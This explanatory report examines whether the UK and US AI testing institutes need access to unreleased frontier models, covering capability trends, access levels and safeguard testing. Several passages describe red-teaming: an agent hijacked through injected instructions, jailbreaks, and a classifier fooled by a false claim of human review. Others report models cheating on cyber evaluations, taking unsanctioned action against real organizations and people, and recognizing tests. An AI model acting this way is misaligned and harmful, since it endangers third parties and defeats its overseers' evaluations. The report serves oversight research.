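# Access to unreleased AI models and computing power as a condition of government expertise

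## Government AI institutes and the models they do not own

An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the rest of the state on what they can do and what harm they might cause. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The frontier models that matter most to the British and American institutes' work belong to private companies, which build them and mostly decide what government testers may see and when. Much of AI policy now depends on whether government experts can keep up under that arrangement.

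### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are known as developers. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that govern those calculations to improve the results. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored as a very large file. Anyone who has the file and enough processors can run the model, copy it, look inside it or train it further. The processor time needed for this work is called compute.

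Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and run the models there to answer customers' requests. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone can download and run them. A government lab can test an open-weight model without asking permission, but to test any other model it needs a customer account or the developer's cooperation.

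A customer account gives access to a model with its safeguards on. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* defines safeguards as "the protections in place to make sure AI behaves as intended". They include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters that block certain questions or answers, and monitoring of what users do. After two years of testing, the British institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried. A tester who asks a public model for help with a dangerous procedure and gets a refusal therefore learns that the safeguards held on that occasion, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

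After training a model, a developer may spend weeks or months testing it and adding safeguards, and its own staff may already be using the model to write code or do research. Until the developer offers the model to the public, it is an unreleased model, and developers often hold stronger models than the ones they sell. Outsiders know only what the developer tells them about an unreleased model, unless the developer grants them privileged access, which is any access to a model or to information about it that ordinary customers do not have. Outsiders who use this access to evaluate a model before its release are running a pre-deployment test.

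### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in the same month that it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute, and both names are abbreviated as AISI. It is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. Its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute presents its new name as the sign of a "clearer, more focused remit", but its research still covers a wide range of subjects, including cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and whether AI systems can manipulate people or copy themselves without permission.

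The AI Security Institute is well resourced for a government research unit. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It also has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. In a sympathetic opinion piece, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests and with drawing good technical people into government on lower pay than companies offer.

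The AI Security Institute's leadership changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in the middle of the year. In September the government announced that Jade Leung would step back, because of personal circumstances, from two full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

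Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of developers. They describe its access as having been "under threat". Most of those developers are American or have American owners, so the UK institute is further from the companies it depends on than its American counterpart is, despite being better funded. An early agreement between the two institutes was meant to help. In the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two governments undertook to test models jointly, exchange staff and share model access.

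### One American center, three names

The American body has had more difficulty. Originally called the US AI Safety Institute, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki that should be treated with some care, the institute was announced at the time of the Bletchley summit, Elizabeth Kelly was appointed its first director in February 2024, and its initial budget of $10 million came that March.

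In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats this as a real shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group which also cares about safety, nonetheless welcomed the center's attention to security flaws and model evaluation in *Commerce transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group's president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers now needed to give the center enough resources and authority.

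On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The duties of the American center, CAISSI, are more mixed than AISI's. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests abroad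 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Trade promotion and testing need not conflict, but they draw on the same few people. In March, a NIST slide presentation (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, including the spread of American AI and competition with China. Only one, the secure deployment of American AI, is close to testing new models at home.

The US center for AI safety also has few staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, calls the center "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If the wiki's figure is right, the center started with the same amount in 2024. The budget comparison leaves out AISI's access to national computing facilities.

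The center's directors have changed quickly. In April 2026 the administration hired a director, named in 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) as Collin Burns, and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months and gave no public reason. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, reported that Arvind Raman would take over, but in November the center still had no permanent leader and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

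The center's reporting line has been shifting too. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

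Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicize judgments on subjects as serious as bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Supporters answer that a unit close to the president would have more influence and might get more money. There is not yet enough public evidence to tell which prediction is right. A unit with $10 million and an acting director could use a powerful backer, but it would also struggle to resist pressure from one.

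The center has gone quieter about results for individual models, which supports the critics. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still issues guidance, so ABC News goes a bit too far in saying that it has stopped publishing its research. In October the center joined the National Security Agency and others in issuing advice on how to handle AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). In early December NIST was also inviting comments, until February 22, 2027, on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extent to which help from an AI model improves what a person can do. The assessment shown on the center's page in late November was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June that CAISI could test without the developer's permission.

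### Standards, and the argument for access

A technical standard is a document that sets shared terms, requirements or methods of measurement so that different people can build or test something in the same way and compare results. Committees write most standards. Their members come from companies, government agencies, universities and sometimes civil society, and they draft, comment and vote until they agree. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it can become binding in practice when a law, a regulator or a large buyer refers to it. Agencies such as NIST also publish official guidance, which works in much the same way but without a committee vote. Here, a standards expert is anyone who drafts or votes on such documents for AI. Some of these experts work alongside the government's model testers, but many do not.

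Government AI institutes cannot buy unreleased models, so they lack the independence that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has in testing cars. The agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyzes and publishes the data, and sets national safety standards. It does not need any carmaker's goodwill to do this, because it can buy the cars.

The claim that government experts, including standards experts, will fall behind without privileged access has three parts. They need access to the models before release, because someone who sees each model only after release, with its safeguards on, will always be writing about the previous generation and may misjudge even that one. They need compute, because access is of little use to a tester who can't run the model many times, with different tools and prompts, to find out the most it can do. And they need lasting terms, because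 building a team that knows how to test these systems takes years, and a developer can end a voluntary arrangement much faster. AISI describes its own strengths in nearly the same terms: pre-deployment access, priority on public computers, and "long-term resourcing commitments".

Some parts of the argument could be right and others wrong. Model testers may need early access even if standards writers do not, since someone can specify a sound way to measure something without having handled the newest example of it. Money and steady leadership may also matter more than any of the three, and CAISSI's recent history gives some support to this view.

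The main events so far, by date:

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries launch their institutes.
- **August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute signs its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **May 2026:** CAISI adds agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the subject of CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
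- **June 2026:** A US executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review.
- **September 2026:** AISI faces the withholding of models it would otherwise have tested.
- **October 2026:** The withholding ends in a reversal.

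## Does expertise decay without hands-on access? The argument and the alternatives

The idea that governments lose track of AI unless they study it first-hand is older than the institutes. Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI develops faster than governments make policy, and that companies know much more about their systems than officials do, so officials tend to learn of a problem after it has done some damage. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people.

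Their proposal was milder than the claim about unreleased models. Most of what they wanted governments to measure was already public: research papers, datasets, products in use, and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The demand for privileged access came later, once governments tried to do the work. They started with very little expertise. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became AISI, wrote in its first progress report in September 2023 that the department had employed just one full-time frontier AI researcher a few months earlier.

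According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute measures progress so that government can prepare, and bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre then write advice for businesses. If the institute's understanding is out of date, that advice could be too.

Hands-on access is necessary only if four things are true: unreleased models are better than released ones in ways that matter, capabilities change within months, some testing skill can be learned only by testing, and developers' publications leave gaps. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

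### Unreleased models and the ones on sale

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected security teams, under a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, explains that the company wanted defenders to have a head start before attackers got something similar.

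CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, which was not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the model's score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57%. The best public models in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, scored 41% and 38%. Someone who knew only the public models would have underestimated what AI could do to a browser.

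Versions of a model that share a name can differ in capability. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

This evidence is limited because the gap between unreleased and public models varies by test and may not last. On a set of difficult security puzzles in CAISI's report, GPT-5.5, which was public by the beginning of May, beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66%. On school mathematics contests every leading model scores close to 100%, so those tests can't separate them. By July, as UK AISI / CAISI (2026) noted in a joint assessment, four publicly released closed models had solved "The Last Ones", another simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An expert who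 paid for public models could have learned much of what Mythos Preview revealed, but about three months late and with safeguards on. How much that delay matters depends on how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

### How fast capabilities move

AISI's measurements are the best evidence on speed, although they cover only one field. Its testers use a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To test a model, they run it on all the tasks and calculate its time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

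In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any one model changes that estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend.

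Other groups get similar numbers. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. METR, a research nonprofit that has also done work inside Anthropic, measures software tasks more generally, and AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results.

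AISI's tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. Without the lower limit, the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do, and AISI is building harder tests. A tester who had last worked with the models of late 2025 would have had little reason to think that the old tests needed replacing.

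Experts may not need access while progress follows a steady curve, because they can extend the line from the last published measurement, as economists do with last quarter's figures. This method fails when progress leaves the curve, as it did in April 2026. Anyone who had extended the February trend would have underestimated both new models, and finding that out required access to Mythos Preview.

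A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and its simulated networks have no defenders.

### How wrong is an expert with an old model?

A simple calculation shows how far an expert can fall behind when AI progresses quickly. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and the newest system an expert has worked with is *L* months old. Capability has since doubled *L/d* times, so the expert underestimates it by a factor of 2^(*L/d*). If *d* is 4 and *L* is 6, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. An expert who believes the best models can manage one-hour tasks would then be unaware that they can manage tasks of almost three hours.

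| Doubling time | 2 months behind | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the example) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Expertise decays for only some of these experts. Someone who always gets models six months late is wrong by the same factor every year, as long as the doubling time holds. The error grows only when access stops, because *L* then rises by a month every month. At AISI's February rate, an expert who went a year without a new model would be wrong by a factor of almost six.

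Under the formula, a short head start also makes little difference. Seeing a model two weeks before release, rather than on the day, changes the factor by about 7%. If such a brief look is worth having, it must be for another reason, perhaps that the tester gets a version customers never see, or that the developer can still act on the results before the release.

The calculation treats capability as one number that rises smoothly, but models improve unevenly and sometimes cross a threshold, so a factor of two or three can't describe every gap between them. In their joint test, UK AISI and CAISI measured how often models could build an attack that runs any code the attacker likes on the target machine. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average.

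The formula also omits elicitation and what experts learn by reading and talking to colleagues. Elicitation matters because an expert can badly misjudge even the newest model by testing it poorly. The formula also covers only knowledge of what models can do. Knowing how to design a fair comparison or report uncertainty surely goes out of date more slowly.

### Skills that come from practice

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but can't fully write down. Harry Collins gave a classic example in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser developed at a Canadian defense laboratory. Collins found no team that had built a working laser from published papers alone. The teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built one, and advice from a middleman who had never built one was not enough. Successful builders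 had got some important details right without noticing, such as the length of an electrical lead.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers relied on judgment because neither theory nor computer simulation could fully predict how a new design would behave, and newcomers took years to acquire that judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the skill could disappear even though the documents survived, and a country that wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it.

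In AI testing, as with the electrical lead, details of the setup can change the result. Testers used to limit the number of tokens a model could use on a task without much thought, until AISI and the company Irregular found that recent models need high limits to show their full ability on cyber tasks. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics problems, it used a short prompt from the developer with instructions for laying out the answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

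Newer models also cause problems that people hadn't seen in older ones. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a raw score may not measure what the tester thinks it does. In another routine cyber test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and AISI then tightened the security of its testing. Readers of these reports know to look for both problems, but the next model may go wrong in some other way.

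Still, the comparison with lasers has a weakness, because testing software and some AI models, unlike lasers, can be downloaded. AISI has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since April 2024, and has since published a protocol for elicitation experiments and parts of its engineering playbook. A newcomer can run the same test on the same open-weight model and see whether the results match. CAISI also repeats some of a developer's published tests to check that its own set-up works.

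Nuclear expertise has also lasted better than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument might suggest. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, yet its laboratories still assess the stockpile every year, with the help of simulations and experiments that cost billions of dollars. Practice on substitutes can apparently preserve expertise for decades if it is funded. But those laboratories mostly maintain designs they already know, while an AI institute has to judge new designs every few months and has had little time to develop its judgment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to November 2023.

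Collins later gave another reason for doubt in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), where he and Robert Evans argued that people can learn to discuss and judge a field well by talking at length with its practitioners, without practicing it themselves. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and in one written test a panel of experts in the field failed to tell his answers from a physicist's.

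If Collins and Evans are right, testers need practice, but a standards expert may need only regular and frank contact with testers. The claim that expertise decays without hands-on access would then be much narrower. Their view also leaves open whether testers must practice on unreleased models or can use something easier to get.

### Developers' own reports

Developers usually publish a report with each major model, including results from versions and tools that nobody else has seen. British prime minister Rishi Sunak made a common complaint about these reports in October 2023, when he said that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework".

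CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, showed how much results depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek had published results that put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI ran its own tests, including some that are not public, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. DeepSeek seems to have reported its scores honestly, but on tests that favored its model.

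Z.ai's report on GLM-5.2 was similarly one-sided. The company placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI, using its own software benchmark, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai reported no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, safeguards, or whether an attacker could hijack the model while it was working for someone else, which are the subjects a government most wants to know about.

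CAISI has interests too, since it is supposed to promote American AI. NIST presented its first DeepSeek evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Committing to a list of benchmarks in advance doesn't help if the list is slanted. But the British results on cyber capabilities agree fairly well with CAISI's, which makes a serious slant unlikely in that area.

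Developers sometimes publish unwelcome facts about their own work. Z.ai, for example, warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at exploiting security flaws. Developers more readily publish such facts about each other's work. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Outside experts can check the GLM-5.3 result because the model's weights are public. A report on an unreleased model tells them what to check, but they can't check it without access to the model.

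### Practicing on open-weight models

Open-weight models are the best alternative to privileged access. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on cloud servers. A tester who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that providers can't change or withdraw a copy that someone already has, so a tester can repeat an experiment years later.

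Countries without a frontier developer can also do this work. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on October 30, 2026, and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

How much an expert can learn this way depends mainly on how far behind open-weight models are. CAISI estimates the lag with a method borrowed from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then finds when the leading American models reached the same ability as the open-weight model. By this estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the same scale, GPT-5.5's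 odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones, and in November it found the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap has since narrowed. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

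The scores, in percent, come from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
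| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Open-weight models nearly match closed ones on questions with short answers, but they fall behind on long practical tasks such as building an attack or rewriting a program. An expert who practiced only on open-weight models would therefore have a poor idea of how well AI can hack, even with a good idea of how well it does on exams.

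On cyber tasks alone, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag released closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, an expert with access only to open-weight models would underestimate the capability of released closed models by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, and that of unreleased models by more.

More models have come out since. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same joint test. CAISI, testing alone two weeks earlier, had given GLM-5.2 21%, which is some indication of how much scores vary. GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI, ranks it first among open-weight models in that field but 6-7 months behind the leading models.

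Open-weight testing needs less permission than the alternatives, but it still depends on the developer's choices, and a company that publishes weights today can stop with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on safety and security controls. The British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

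The lag estimates also depend on privileged access to American models. To measure how far behind the Chinese models were, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, versions the public can't get. Without that access, the government could still have tested GLM-5.2 thoroughly, but it would have had much more trouble interpreting the results.

### Paying for access after release

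A government office can also buy access to the newest public models. These are the right models for testing whether a member of the public could get help with an attack, and CAISI ran its safeguard tests on the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Small tests are also cheap. AISI calculates that one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 at list prices. Lyptus Research's study included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both already public, and its doubling time was close to AISI's, so public models are enough to show at least the general trend.

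A customer can't easily see the most that a model can do, because the safeguards stay on. CAISI ran its capability tests without the system-level safeguards for that reason.

Some models remain restricted after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A government laboratory would probably qualify, but it would then have a form of privileged access that depended on the developer's approval. Buying a model also means testing it when it is already in use, so any alarming findings come too late to influence the release.

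### Hiring people from the developers

Collins's laser builders learned from people who had already built one, and a government can hire people who have already built AI models. AISI grew this way. By February 2024, it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers in about four months. A former employee of a developer knows how teams train models, which tests they trust and what they tend to leave out of their reports, little of which is in any handbook.

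Confidentiality agreements limit what recruits from AI companies can pass on. Their knowledge of particular models starts to go out of date as soon as they leave, though their sense of how to run an experiment will last much longer. Governments also have to manage conflicts of interest, especially when a recruit still owns shares in a former employer.

Nuclear history suggests that experienced people help a great deal but are not enough on their own. William Penney worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War and then led the design of Britain's bomb. Britain still didn't test a bomb until more than five years after the government decided to build one, though much of that time went into producing plutonium.

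Hiring and access probably also support each other. A good researcher who could work with the newest models at a company has less reason to join an institute that can't get them, so an institute that lost its access might also lose some staff.

### Dependence on the companies under test

Privileged access also gives an institute a reason to keep a company happy, because the institute needs the company's permission to do its work. It might soften a finding, agree to leave something out, or avoid questions the company would dislike. This can happen without any dishonesty, since staff who work with the company's engineers for months may come to share their views.

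AISI's published work gives some reassurance, because it shows that the institute is willing to embarrass its partners. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the same kind of attack during one of AISI's own tests. But readers can't tell from publications which questions testers decided not to ask, so the reassurance is limited.

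The American record is harder to interpret. On NIST's list of CAISI's work, every assessment of a particular developer's models since the center was renamed in June 2025 concerns DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, all Chinese companies. These assessments use American models for comparison. This pattern could reflect dependence on American companies, the president's orders to evaluate Chinese models, or both. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

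The alternatives are worse than privileged access for finding out what the newest models can do, but they help protect an institute from depending on developers. An institute that practices on open-weight models, buys access to public ones and hires experienced people will rarely be more than several months behind. If a developer refuses to give it a model, it can't examine that model but keeps most of its competence, whereas an institute that had relied on developers for everything could lose its competence as well.

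## Levels of access, from a public interface to a model's internals

Access to a model can range from a customer account to months inside the developer's offices. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager made an early attempt to classify access by what a researcher can do with a model: sample its answers, train it further, inspect its inner workings or modify them. From interviews and published papers, they found that lack of access often held back safety research, but that the access researchers needed varied a lot by subject. They favored structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets approved researchers do specific things to it through a special interface.

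*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and "outside-the-box" access. Black-box access only lets a tester send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model, while outside-the-box access covers the developer's documents, data and internal test results. The paper also argues that auditors should state what access they had, because a clean result means less if they had only black-box access.

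Later writers have mostly refined this scheme. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, uses three tiers that Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed that January. The lowest tier is black-box access with basic documents. The middle tier adds some internal data, some further training and fuller documents, and the top tier gives access to everything. The six levels below split the same range more finely. Developers don't have to grant them in order. For example, a company can show a tester its documents without sharing the weights.

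### Queries through the public interface

A tester with a customer account can find out how a product treats its customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least this much access. Queries are easy to repeat, the same method works on any model, and the answers are those that real users would get.

Public products can have serious flaws that take experts to find. In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not use them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which feeds an AI agent instructions from someone other than its user, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer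 systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the design, but the team attacked the released version. A skilled team with only ordinary customers' access might have found the same flaws, though probably more slowly.

Black-box tests are less useful when they find no problems, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and their own assumptions shape which ones they try. Casper and colleagues add that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can easily misjudge why a model gave a particular answer.

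### A version with safeguards reduced or removed

A developer can give testers a version of a model that answers harmful requests instead of refusing them, usually called a helpful-only model. The developer can also switch off the filters around the model. Testers can then see answers that a refusal would hide, and try each safeguard separately to find out which one fails.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described the access they had given government testers. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also turned off selected safeguards during tests and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. AISI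 found a flaw, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off many warnings.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defense. Anthropic also showed them live scores from its classifiers, the filters that rate each exchange for danger, so they could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to working. One early classifier let harmful material through if the text falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so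 well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the one vulnerability.

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of safeguards, and NIST credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. All four organizations had reasons to present the collaboration as a success, and none compared the results with what the same testers could have found through customer accounts. OpenAI did write that some of the failures would have been much harder to find for attackers who lacked AISI's access. That is evidence that the access mattered, but it also means AISI spent some of its time on flaws that few criminals would have found.

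### The model's full reasoning text

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who reads the full text can see whether a model reached the right answer for a bad reason, or behaved well only after recognizing a test. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it read the model's reasoning and found passages that identified the task as an evaluation, which the answers alone would not have shown. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had redacted from its public report, including some longer extracts from the reasoning, and wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

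A safeguard's reasoning can be just as useful. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor conversations for misuse, and AISI found weaknesses more efficiently by reading those models' reasoning.

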